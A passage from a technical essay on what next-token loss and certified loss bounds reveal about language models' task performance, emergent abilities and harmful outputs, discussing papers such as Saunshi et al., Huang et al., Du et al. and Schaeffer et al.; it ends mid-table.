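The proof assumes greedy decoding, although a similar result holds for random sampling if the model is confident enough. Veličković and colleagues tested the result on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters. As the strings grew, the probability of the correct final 1 collapsed in both models, while the average losses on the two kinds of string converged. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

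Loss can also rank two models wrongly on a task with one-token answers, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence $c$ every time and is right in a share $a$ of cases, its loss is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c).$$

Choosing between two models by loss can mean picking the less accurate one. A model with 60% confidence and 70% accuracy has a loss of 0.63 nats. One with 99% confidence and 85% accuracy has a higher loss, 0.70 nats, because each of its errors has a loss of 4.6 nats. It would need about 86.5% accuracy to match the first model's loss. Veličković and colleagues looked for such cases among the checkpoints of a model trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and found that they arose mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

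Prediction smoothing changes the loss without changing accuracy at all, because the most likely token stays the same.

### A guarantee for classification tasks

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proved in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that a model with a small enough excess loss must be useful for a certain kind of classification. To decide whether a film review is positive, for example, one can append "This movie is" to the review and compare the model's probabilities for next words such as "good" and "boring". More generally, a linear classifier multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the total as the label.

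Their central assumption is that the task can be solved in this way if one knows the true next-word probabilities. They call a task $(\tau, B)$-natural if some linear classifier, with no weight larger than $B$ in absolute value, has a classification loss of at most $\tau$ on those probabilities. For a model with an average excess loss of $\varepsilon$ nats, the best linear classifier on the model's own probabilities then satisfies

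$$\text{classification loss} \;\le\; \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

$\gamma$ measures how well the corpus covers the task. Each task input must be at least $\gamma$ times as frequent among the contexts in the corpus as it is in the task. If the task's inputs make up one millionth of those contexts, $\gamma$ is one millionth. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which the proof applies to each next-word prediction. Dividing by $\gamma$ allows for the worst case, in which all the model's excess loss falls on the task. Saunshi and colleagues note that, in this case, a task with a 0.001 share of the corpus could have an excess loss of $1000\varepsilon$.

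With $\gamma$ at one in a million and $B = 1$, the added term stays below 0.1 only if the excess loss is below five billionths of a nat. Even $B = 1$ is optimistic, because the usual classification losses become small only when the weighted total is about 1 or more, and with weights of at most 1 this requires the indicative words to have nearly all the probability. If they have only 10% of it, $B$ has to be about 10, and the excess loss must be 100 times smaller still. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that prompts help because they make the indicative words more likely.

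The certified values are too high for this theorem to give a useful guarantee, even without dilution. If a floor of 3 bits were proven, LLaMA2-7B's certificate would limit the excess to 0.89 nats. With $\gamma$ and $B$ both set to 1, an excess of that size makes the added term 1.33. The theorem covers the hinge loss, and a classifier with all its weights at zero already achieves a hinge loss of 1 without using the text.

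The assumption about the tasks is more realistic. Saunshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on GPT-2 small's probabilities for about 30 relevant words. It correctly labelled 82.6% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and 85.4% when a suitable prompt followed each sentence. A classifier that used the network's 768 internal features did better, at 87.5% and 89.4%, so the output probabilities don't contain everything useful that the network computes.

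The dependence on $\gamma$ may also be far too pessimistic. If the model's errors are spread randomly over contexts, a refined version of the theorem replaces $\gamma$ with a number close to 1, and the bound is no looser for rare tasks. But this number depends on which contexts the particular model's errors occur in, which the average loss doesn't measure.

### Loss and benchmark scores across models

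Across existing models, loss on suitable text correlates closely with benchmark scores. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they collected about 100 million characters of recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training: web pages for knowledge, GitHub code (mostly Python) for programming, and research papers for mathematics.

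The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers measured loss per character. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) writes this measure as a product:

$$\text{bits per character} = \text{bits per token} \times \text{tokens per character}.$$

A model with a loss of 3.0 bits per token and four characters per token has a loss of 0.75 bits per character. One with 3.6 bits per token and five characters per token has a loss of 0.72 bits per character, so it predicts text better despite its higher loss per token.

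The average benchmark score had a correlation of −0.93 with bits per character, and a straight line predicted the score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95. The relationship also held for models with unusual architectures.

The correlation depended heavily on the text used to measure loss. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on program code. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they measured loss on textbooks instead of web pages. The dilution limit would lead us to expect this, since text closer to the task contains more of the predictions that the task needs.

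Huang and colleagues call the relationship "a universal principle", which is too strong for the evidence. They included only well-trained base models, which developers had not yet tuned for conversation. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because Qwen's training data appeared to contain benchmark questions, including some test questions. The Qwen models scored higher than their loss predicted, as did DeepSeek's programming models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek models were trained on task-specific data but couldn't confirm it. A developer can evidently raise a benchmark score by more than the loss on general text would suggest.

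The fitted line also can't reliably predict which of two models with similar losses will score higher. If each model's score deviates independently from the line by about 3.1 points, the scores of two models with the same loss will typically differ by about 4.4 points.

### The correlations reported for the certificates

In their second paper, Lotfi and colleagues write that their bounds "are predictive of downstream performance", and report correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity on other datasets. They calculated these correlations from estimates of the quantity that the token-level bound limits, the expected loss on redrawn next tokens, rather than from the certified values. To make the estimates, they used LLaMA2-7B in place of the true source to generate 10,000 next tokens after contexts from Amber, and measured how well GPT-2 models of four sizes predicted them.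 They then compared the results with test scores that OpenAI had published for the same four models.

A correlation of 0.979 across four models is weak evidence. By the standard approximation, four independent observations give it a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to almost 1. The four models also belong to one family and improve steadily with size, so any quantity that changes steadily with size will correlate strongly with their scores. For example, the logarithm of the number of parameters has a correlation of about 0.97 with their mean accuracy, almost the same as the estimated loss.

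The 99.1% correlation is even less surprising because perplexity is another way of expressing next-token loss. The correlation shows that models which predict one kind of text well also predict other kinds well. The accuracy tests are also close to next-token prediction, since in each one the model has to supply a missing word in a passage.

The certificates themselves rank the GPT-2 models in the opposite order from accuracy:

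| Published GPT-2 model | Certificate (bits per token) | Mean accuracy on three missing-word tests |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 72.3% |
| 355 million parameters | 8.50 | 78.3% |
| 774 million parameters | 10.47 | 80.5% |

If certificates predicted performance, a lower certified loss would go with higher accuracy. Here the two rise together, with a correlation of 0.89. Three points are weak statistical evidence, as are four, but the reversal has the same cause as for LLaMA2, which is that the model files get larger while the amount of data stays fixed. Rounding may also contribute, because the certificates apply to rounded models while OpenAI tested the original ones.

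Lotfi and colleagues show that the quantity they bound moves in the same direction as accuracy in one family of models, but the upper limit they prove for it does not.

### Models with the same loss

If loss determined performance, models with equal loss would perform equally well. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this with networks trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. They used artificial text from sources with known probabilities, so they could calculate the entropy floor and train networks until their loss came very close to it. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features, a method called linear probing.

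Larger networks had better features even when the loss was almost the same. Increasing the size improved probe accuracy by 6.9% on text from a random grammar, 4.5% on text from a hidden Markov model (a simple random process with unobserved states) and 2.0% on text generated by Meta's OPT language models. Accuracy also kept improving after the loss had levelled off.

The researchers also trained one network with an extra objective designed to spoil its features without affecting its loss. For the grammar text, where the entropy floor is 3.196, they obtained these results on two classification tasks:

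| Network | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical network whose features are the correct probabilities for the hidden word. It has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy. This shows that the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues can't fully explain what makes a trained network useful. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because these tasks are evidently not "natural" in the theorem's sense.

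These experiments matter more when a developer fine-tunes a language model or trains a classifier on its internal features than when someone only prompts it. Two networks that both predict perfectly give the same probabilities on text from the source, so they would answer prompts of that kind in the same way and differ only in their internal features. Real language models have a loss above the floor, and two with the same loss can also differ in their answers, because their errors can fall on different contexts.

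Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They prove that ordinary training favours flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss, and in their experiments the flatter networks had better features.

The explanation doesn't seem to apply everywhere. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained similar fill-in networks on strings of symbols that describe molecules and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting chemical properties. In one experiment, a small network's loss fell throughout four passes over its training data, but on 26 of the 36 tasks a lower loss went with worse results from linear probing. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass. Measures based on flatness didn't reliably predict performance either.

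Dilution can't explain this result, because the loss on the molecules used in the tasks also fell. The networks became better at filling in the missing symbols of those molecules while their features became less useful for predicting the molecules' properties. Increasing the size of the network, by contrast, usually improved both loss and task performance. Sagawa and Kojima studied a specialized type of model, so the figure of 26 out of 36 is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in models of ordinary language.

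### Several attempts at the same task

A model can also succeed at a task by trying repeatedly. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws $N$ answers from the model and keeps the best one according to some check, such as running a piece of code. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that success then depends on a quantity they call the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

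Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer drawn from the source of the data, and $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ are the probabilities that the source and the model give to the whole answer. The coverage profile is the share of the source's answers for which $\hat\pi$ is at least $N$ times smaller than $\pi$, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ over the source's answers, so it can be low even when the model makes a small share of them far too unlikely.

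For example, suppose every prompt has exactly one correct answer, which the source always gives. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 95% of prompts and about 0.00005 on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats per answer) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Success with one attempt | 50% | 95% |
| Success with 20 attempts | 99.9999% | 95% |

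Model B has the lower loss and does much better with a single attempt, but Model A does better with 20 attempts, so no single ranking by loss could be right for both uses.

A small KL divergence does limit the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)},$$

so the number of attempts that guarantees a given success rate grows exponentially with the divergence. For the earlier example of 200 tokens with a divergence of 20 nats, bringing the limit on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ down to 10% would take about $10^{87}$ attempts.

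Real models do much better than this worst case. In experiments with a puzzle about paths through a graph, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but coverage didn't get worse. Chen and colleagues explain this by proving that next-token training can achieve good coverage with less data than a low KL divergence requires. Their main theorem, like the result on imitation learning, assumes that the true source is among the candidate models.

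In the same puzzle, the divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and a lower loss sometimes went with less success in best-of-N sampling. In those cases, a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have kept a worse one for best-of-N sampling. Coverage can't simply replace loss in a certificate, because calculating it requires the true probabilities of whole answers. Chen and colleagues instead propose comparing a small number of candidate models directly with each other, in a kind of tournament.

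### When loss predicts scores

Some attempts to predict task performance from loss work well, and others fail on ordinary benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier experiments by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly enough as loss fell for a simple curve to fit. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse as loss fell, changed direction, or jumped after little progress.

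The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to test score. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 appeared to score much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

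Results for the same task also differed between research groups. Scores on the CommonsenseQA test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's data because the models' losses were too close together. A trend is easier to see when losses vary more, so the wide range of models in the study by Huang and colleagues probably contributed to its high correlations.

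These counts come from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods could make the predictions more reliable. Shared training data seems to be an important condition for such predictions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. A shared tokenizer therefore mainly makes losses per token comparable, and a shared model family may matter less than one would think.

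A likely explanation is that models trained on the same text make errors in similar places, so the loss on a rare task falls along with the average loss, although the dilution limit doesn't require this. The relationship can fail when models are trained on different data, because one model's data may contain far more examples of the task than the data of another model with the same average loss.

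Loss is most useful for comparing models on a task when the models were trained on the same data, the loss is measured on text close to the task, and earlier models have shown a steady trend on that task. Fine-tuning for conversation or training on benchmark questions can make the comparison unreliable.

Even under these conditions, the prediction should start from the measured loss, because a developer who relied on the certified bounds would have chosen the smallest model in both the GPT-2 and LLaMA2 families.

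## What a loss bound says about emergent abilities

On some tasks, models perform at chance level over a wide range of losses and then begin to improve as loss falls. Researchers call such abilities emergent, but they disagree about what the word means and whether the sudden improvement comes from the model or from the scoring. Certificates cannot detect emergence under any of their definitions, because the change in loss that accompanies a new ability is usually much smaller than the margin in the proof.

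### Emergence in size and in loss

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chi and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores is therefore not enough to predict it. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives the example of adding numbers with several digits. Models with 100 million to 13 billion parameters did about as well as random guessing, and performance jumped beyond that size. Perplexity, by contrast, improves predictably over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

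Defining emergence by model size is awkward because a small model trained on more or better data can outperform a large one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that LLaMA-13B can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU's exam questions. They instead call an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower one have it.

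To study this, the researchers trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens each. The 12 test datasets, in English and Chinese, cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronouns, exams and mathematical word problems.

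When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of all sizes fell on largely the same curve for each dataset. For most tasks, this was not true when they plotted scores against computation. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of them), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then climbed gradually.

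The evidence for this threshold comes from only three training runs on one corpus, because the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four datasets. Du and colleagues also found shared curves for the LLaMA and Pythia models, but could not look for the threshold in those models because the largest Pythia model is still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and no intermediate LLaMA checkpoints were available.

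The paper also warns against confusing two kinds of loss. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x) = e^{-\ell(y\mid x)},$$

where $\ell(y\mid x)$ is the loss on that answer. It has the same form as the training loss but a different value, because the training loss is an average over all tokens in all documents, and some documents have a higher loss than others. If the corpus contains nothing like the prompt, the loss on the answer also depends on how well the model generalizes, which may vary with its size. The shared curves are therefore an experimental finding about models trained on the same data, and do not follow from the definition of loss.

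The figure of 2.2 also does not carry over to other models, since loss depends on the tokenizer and the corpus. To prove that one of Du and colleagues' own models with a measured loss of 2.0 nats was past the threshold, a certificate would need a penalty below 0.2 nats. The penalty in Finzi and colleagues' worked example is 1.8 nats. A held-out test on 100,000 documents, with light smoothing, would have a margin of only about 0.06 nats, so it could establish that the loss is below 2.2. Inferring exam performance from that loss would still rest on the three training runs.

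### Sudden only under a harsh metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability $p$ when the earlier ones are right. If the score counts only answers with every token correct, the expected accuracy under plain sampling is $p^n$. For an answer of 20 tokens this gives:

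| Probability of each correct token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the probability of each token from 0.90 to 0.95 triples the accuracy, from 12% to 36%, but lowers the loss on those tokens by only 0.05 nats each. The 1.8-nat gap in Finzi and colleagues' example is more than 30 times as large. Dilution would make the change in the corpus average even smaller.

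Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test problems, they also found that the smaller models' accuracy was low but above chance. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

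Schaeffer and colleagues then examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scores: exact match, or whether the correct option in a multiple-choice question received the highest probability. This share alone is weak evidence, because the two scores may just be common. They add that BIG-Bench often applies several scores to the same task, and that the other scores mostly showed no emergence.

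The formula explains results on long answers better than results on multiple-choice exams, where the answer is a single letter. Du and colleagues therefore repeated their MMLU and C-Eval tests using a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the correct option. This score also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

The two groups disagree about the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps of one model family, LaMDA, disappeared under this score. Du and colleagues reply that the score can improve without any gain in ability. With four options that are correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100% scores 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 but is no better at telling right answers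 from wrong ones. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing, although this depends on their guess about how the scores were normalized.

The loss on the correct option can fall a lot without the model gaining a new ability, just as accuracy can triple with hardly any drop in loss. If a model's probability for every option rises from 1% to 10%, the loss on the correct one falls by 2.3 nats, but the model is no better at distinguishing it from the others.

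Some jumps also remain under other metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation from French to English among the tasks that the metric argument doesn't explain well. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. The formula gives four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% a value of 8.5, below the cut-off, although most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

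The metric argument is convincing for long exact-match answers but much less so for the exam results. Even where it holds, the jump in accuracy may be what matters to a user. For example, a bank transfer fails whether the account number has one wrong digit or five.

### Deriving skills from falling loss

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive new abilities from falling loss mathematically. They start from a published scaling law for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

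$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

They interpret the constant as the entropy floor and the other two terms as the excess loss. Making both $N$ and $D$ ten times larger roughly halves the excess, even if the total loss hardly changes. Their central idea is that the excess consists largely of misunderstandings. For example, if a sentence says that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that question, all of it excess.

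The derivation has four steps:

1. An unknown process adds multiple-choice comprehension questions to passages of text. Arora and Goyal assume that the model's average loss on these questions is close to its excess loss $\varepsilon$ on ordinary text, to within a factor of about 1.1.
2. They assume that understanding a passage takes $k$ skills, drawn at random from a large set. Competence at a skill is the share of passages requiring it whose questions the model answers correctly.
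3. A model fails a passage if its loss on the questions there is at least 1/2. Since the average loss is about $\varepsilon$, it fails at most a share $\theta = 2\varepsilon$ of all passages.
4. Because the skills are mixed at random, these failures cannot fall too heavily on too many skills.

The last step needs a theorem, since training may have left the errors in any set of passages. Let $H(\theta)$ be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, and let $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,s)$ be the KL divergence between coins with probabilities $u$ and $s$. In slightly rearranged form, the theorem states that if

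$$k\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(bs\,\|\,s) > H(\theta)$$

for some $b > 1$ with $bs < 1$, then at least a share $1-s$ of the skills have a failure rate of at most $b\theta$. The left side reflects how unlikely it is that a given set of failed passages hits a share $s$ of the skills $b$ times too often. The right side reflects how many such sets there are. This is a union bound like the one in the certificates, taken over sets of errors instead of models.

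For example, if each passage involves eight skills and the model fails on 5% of passages, at least 80% of the skills have a failure rate of at most about 16.5%.

The theory also covers combinations of skills. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, the guarantee for pairs of skills becomes as good as it was for single skills. Three such increases extend it to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ such groups, far more than a corpus of ten trillion tokens could contain. A model competent at most of them must therefore handle combinations it has never seen. Arora (2024) reports in a lecture that GPT-4 often succeeded when asked to combine five randomly chosen skills on a random topic. This result supports the conclusion about new combinations but doesn't test the assumptions behind the derivation.

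The assumption about comprehension questions is more doubtful. Arora and Goyal prove that for any excess loss $\varepsilon$ at one position, there is a two-option question that the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. But the options are long lists of words, so the question has little to do with testing comprehension. The copying task of Veličković and colleagues is a counterexample for one kind of text, since a model's average loss on that text can be close to zero even when the model gets the decisive token wrong.

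The assumption that skills mix randomly is also only partly realistic, because chemistry skills, for example, mostly occur together in texts about chemistry. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as mathematics or news, but concede that their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster. A small cluster then has the same dilution problem as any rare task.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show which skills the model has. With 10,000 skills and eight per passage, each skill occurs in about 0.08% of passages. A model that fails 5% of passages could therefore fail every passage that requires one or more of a particular set of about 60 skills. The guarantee also applies only to text from the same source as the training data.

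The certified values are too high to use in the theorem, which gives no information unless $\theta$ is below 1. That requires an excess below 0.5 nats per token. Even if someone proved a floor of 3 bits, LLaMA2-7B's certificate would allow an excess of 0.89 nats. The 5% example requires an excess of 0.025 nats, and prediction smoothing at the level assumed earlier could add twice that by itself. Measured losses also give only a weak guarantee. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the scaling law implies an excess of about 0.25 nats. With eight skills per passage, the theorem then guarantees only that half of the skills have a failure rate below about 78%.

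Later theories explain how sudden gains can occur alongside a smooth loss curve. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), each skill is a separate component of the problem, and some skills are far more common than others. The model acquires each skill along an S-shaped curve, while the total loss follows a scaling law. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* extends the idea of a graph linking skills and texts, and derives both sudden gains and periods without progress. If real models resemble these theories, the total loss averages over skills and hides the sudden gains that mark new abilities.

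### Predicting when an ability will appear

Experimental results since 2025 are mixed on whether loss can predict emergence. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports Du and colleagues. In its experiments, networks of several sizes learned to recall and continue number sequences. Larger networks acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but at about the same held-out loss as smaller ones, except that the smallest network acquired one ability at a somewhat higher loss.

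Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead find large differences between models of the same size trained on the same data in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds (which set the starting weights and the order of the data), and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Average accuracy across seeds rose fairly smoothly with size, so a jump between two single models can mean that one run failed and the next succeeded.

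One-layer networks had perfect accuracy on additions of the length they were trained on, but none could handle longer ones. Even an exact certificate for the training distribution would not reveal this failure.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news text with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. The loss on the answers was also split. When they used a model three times as large, all copies scored around chance or better. Resetting two layers is only a substitute for training from scratch, and the split mostly concerned the answer format. Learning the format can't fully explain the threshold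 Du and colleagues found, because RACE, another multiple-choice test in their study, improved from the start.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed individual abilities through training in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They tested whether the most likely next token was correct for single prompts, such as one that required repeating an earlier sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. The timing varied with the seed. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned the repetition task, but some of the smallest models never did.

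The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to use. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability.

Runs that differ only in their seed usually have similar losses at each step, so these results suggest that such abilities have no exact loss threshold. The results are compatible with Du and colleagues' smooth curves, because a benchmark score averages over many questions (about 14,000 in MMLU), and sudden gains on single questions at different times can add up to a gradual rise.

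Signals inside the network may give earlier warning of new abilities than loss does. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a preprint, describes a formula that uses the growth of an attention pattern to predict when a related ability will appear. With one constant fitted on five Pythia models, the formula predicted the timing for six others with a median error of 5%. A version that used one attention score from the first 0.4% of training, when the ability's own curve was still flat, had a median error of 12.8%. Five of the six test models were variants of the same family trained on deduplicated data, so the result needs repeating on other models. The method also requires knowing which ability to look for and which attention pattern precedes it.

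### Guaranteeing an ability and excluding one

An upper limit on loss can at best guarantee a minimum of competence. Let $\ell$ be the total loss on the correct answer to a question. Plain sampling produces that answer with probability $e^{-\ell}$, and averaging over questions gives, by Jensen's inequality,

$$\text{average accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[e^{-\ell}] \;\ge\; e^{-\mathbb{E}[\ell]}.$$

An average loss of 2.1 nats per answer therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 12%. The accuracy can be much higher. If the model answers 90% of the questions correctly with near certainty and has a loss of 21 nats on each of the others, the average loss is still 2.1 nats, but the accuracy is 90%.

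A certified upper bound on corpus loss can't show that an ability is absent, because the actual loss may be far below the bound, as it is for ordinary GPT-2. A lower bound on the average corpus loss wouldn't show this either, because a rare task hardly affects the average.

Ruling out an ability would require a lower limit on loss for the prompts that call for it. That limit would have to hold for nearly every prompt, not just on average, as the example with 90% accuracy shows. Even then, it would rule out success only under plain sampling. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 2% and every other token less. Its loss is 3.9 nats, yet greedy decoding picks the correct token every time. A model with high loss on the reference answer might also answer correctly in different words.

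Testing the ability directly avoids some of these problems. If a model fails all of 1,000 fresh questions drawn at random, its success rate on such questions is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Even a rate near 0.3% may be too high. If each independent attempt at a question has a 0.3% chance of success, a program that makes 1,000 attempts and can recognize a correct answer will succeed about 95% of the time.

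A failed test also shows only that the model fails when used the way the researchers used it. Du and colleagues recall that word problems like those in GSM8K were thought to be too hard for pre-trained language models until people began prompting the models to write out their reasoning. Tuning a model to follow instructions can also raise its scores. If training continues, the result can soon go out of date. The Pythia models went from failing a task to solving it within about 1,000 steps.

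## What a loss bound says about false and harmful outputs

Next-token loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and some of that text is abusive, prejudiced or wrong. A model with no excess loss would write such text exactly as often as people do. A low loss is therefore not evidence that a model is harmless. For some kinds of fact, a model whose probabilities match its corpus provably must state falsehoods at a certain rate.

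### Imitating the corpus

Developers first train a base model only to predict the corpus, then adjust it for use as an assistant. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls the first objective misaligned with what people want, because it rewards a model for imitating undesirable text too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists stereotypes, leaked private information and advice on illegal activities among the outputs of base models. Models can also inherit the biases of a particular corpus. Research by Dodge and colleagues, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), found that the web collection C4 tends to discuss Arab people more negatively, and that models trained on it do too. *Mission Impossible* (2024) gives a PAC-Bayes argument that a model that fits its corpus well will on average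 mimic it on similar prompts, including any harmful text.

A low enough loss seems to limit how rare harmful text can be in a model's output. Suppose abusive documents make up 1% of the corpus. A model that almost never writes one gives those documents too little probability, which raises its loss on them. If the model's total excess loss is 0.01 nats per document, the data-processing inequality implies that between 0.16% and 3.1% of the documents it writes are abusive.

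That limit requires an extremely small excess. Consider a model that is perfect except that it writes abusive documents at a rate $b$ instead of the corpus rate $a$. Its excess loss per document is

$$a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.01% adds only 0.036 nats per document to the loss, or 0.00007 nats per token if documents have 500 tokens. Reducing it to one in a million instead adds 0.00016 nats per token. Even with a proven entropy floor of 3 bits, LLaMA2-7B's certificate would allow an excess thousands of times as large as that. The certificate therefore doesn't imply that the model imitates the harmful part of its corpus. Base models do imitate it, but the evidence for this comes from their outputs.

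The rate for a particular prompt can also differ greatly from the overall rate. Insults are much more common in an angry forum thread than in the corpus as a whole, so a perfect predictor would produce them more often when continuing such a thread.

Lotfi and colleagues note in the impact statement of their first paper that generalization bounds may not capture biases. A better bound could even reflect more bias, because if two models differ only in how faithfully they reproduce a prejudice in the corpus, the more faithful one has the lower loss.

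### Hidden rare outputs

A model can also write things that never occur in its corpus, with almost no effect on its loss. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to a whole document $x$, and let $R$ be any other distribution over documents, such as one that produces only abuse. Build a new model that writes from $R$ with probability $\eta$ and from $Q$ otherwise:

$$Q'(x) = (1-\eta)\,Q(x) + \eta\,R(x).$$

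Since $R(x)$ can't be negative, $Q'(x)$ is at least $(1-\eta)Q(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log Q'(x) \;\le\; -\log Q(x) + \log\frac{1}{1-\eta}.$$

The inequality holds for every document, so it also holds for the average over any corpus or test set. If $\eta$ is 1%, the loss rises by at most 0.01 nats per document, whatever $R$ contains.

| Share of generated documents replaced | Largest increase in loss per document (nats) | Per token, for 500-token documents (nats) |
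|---|---|---|
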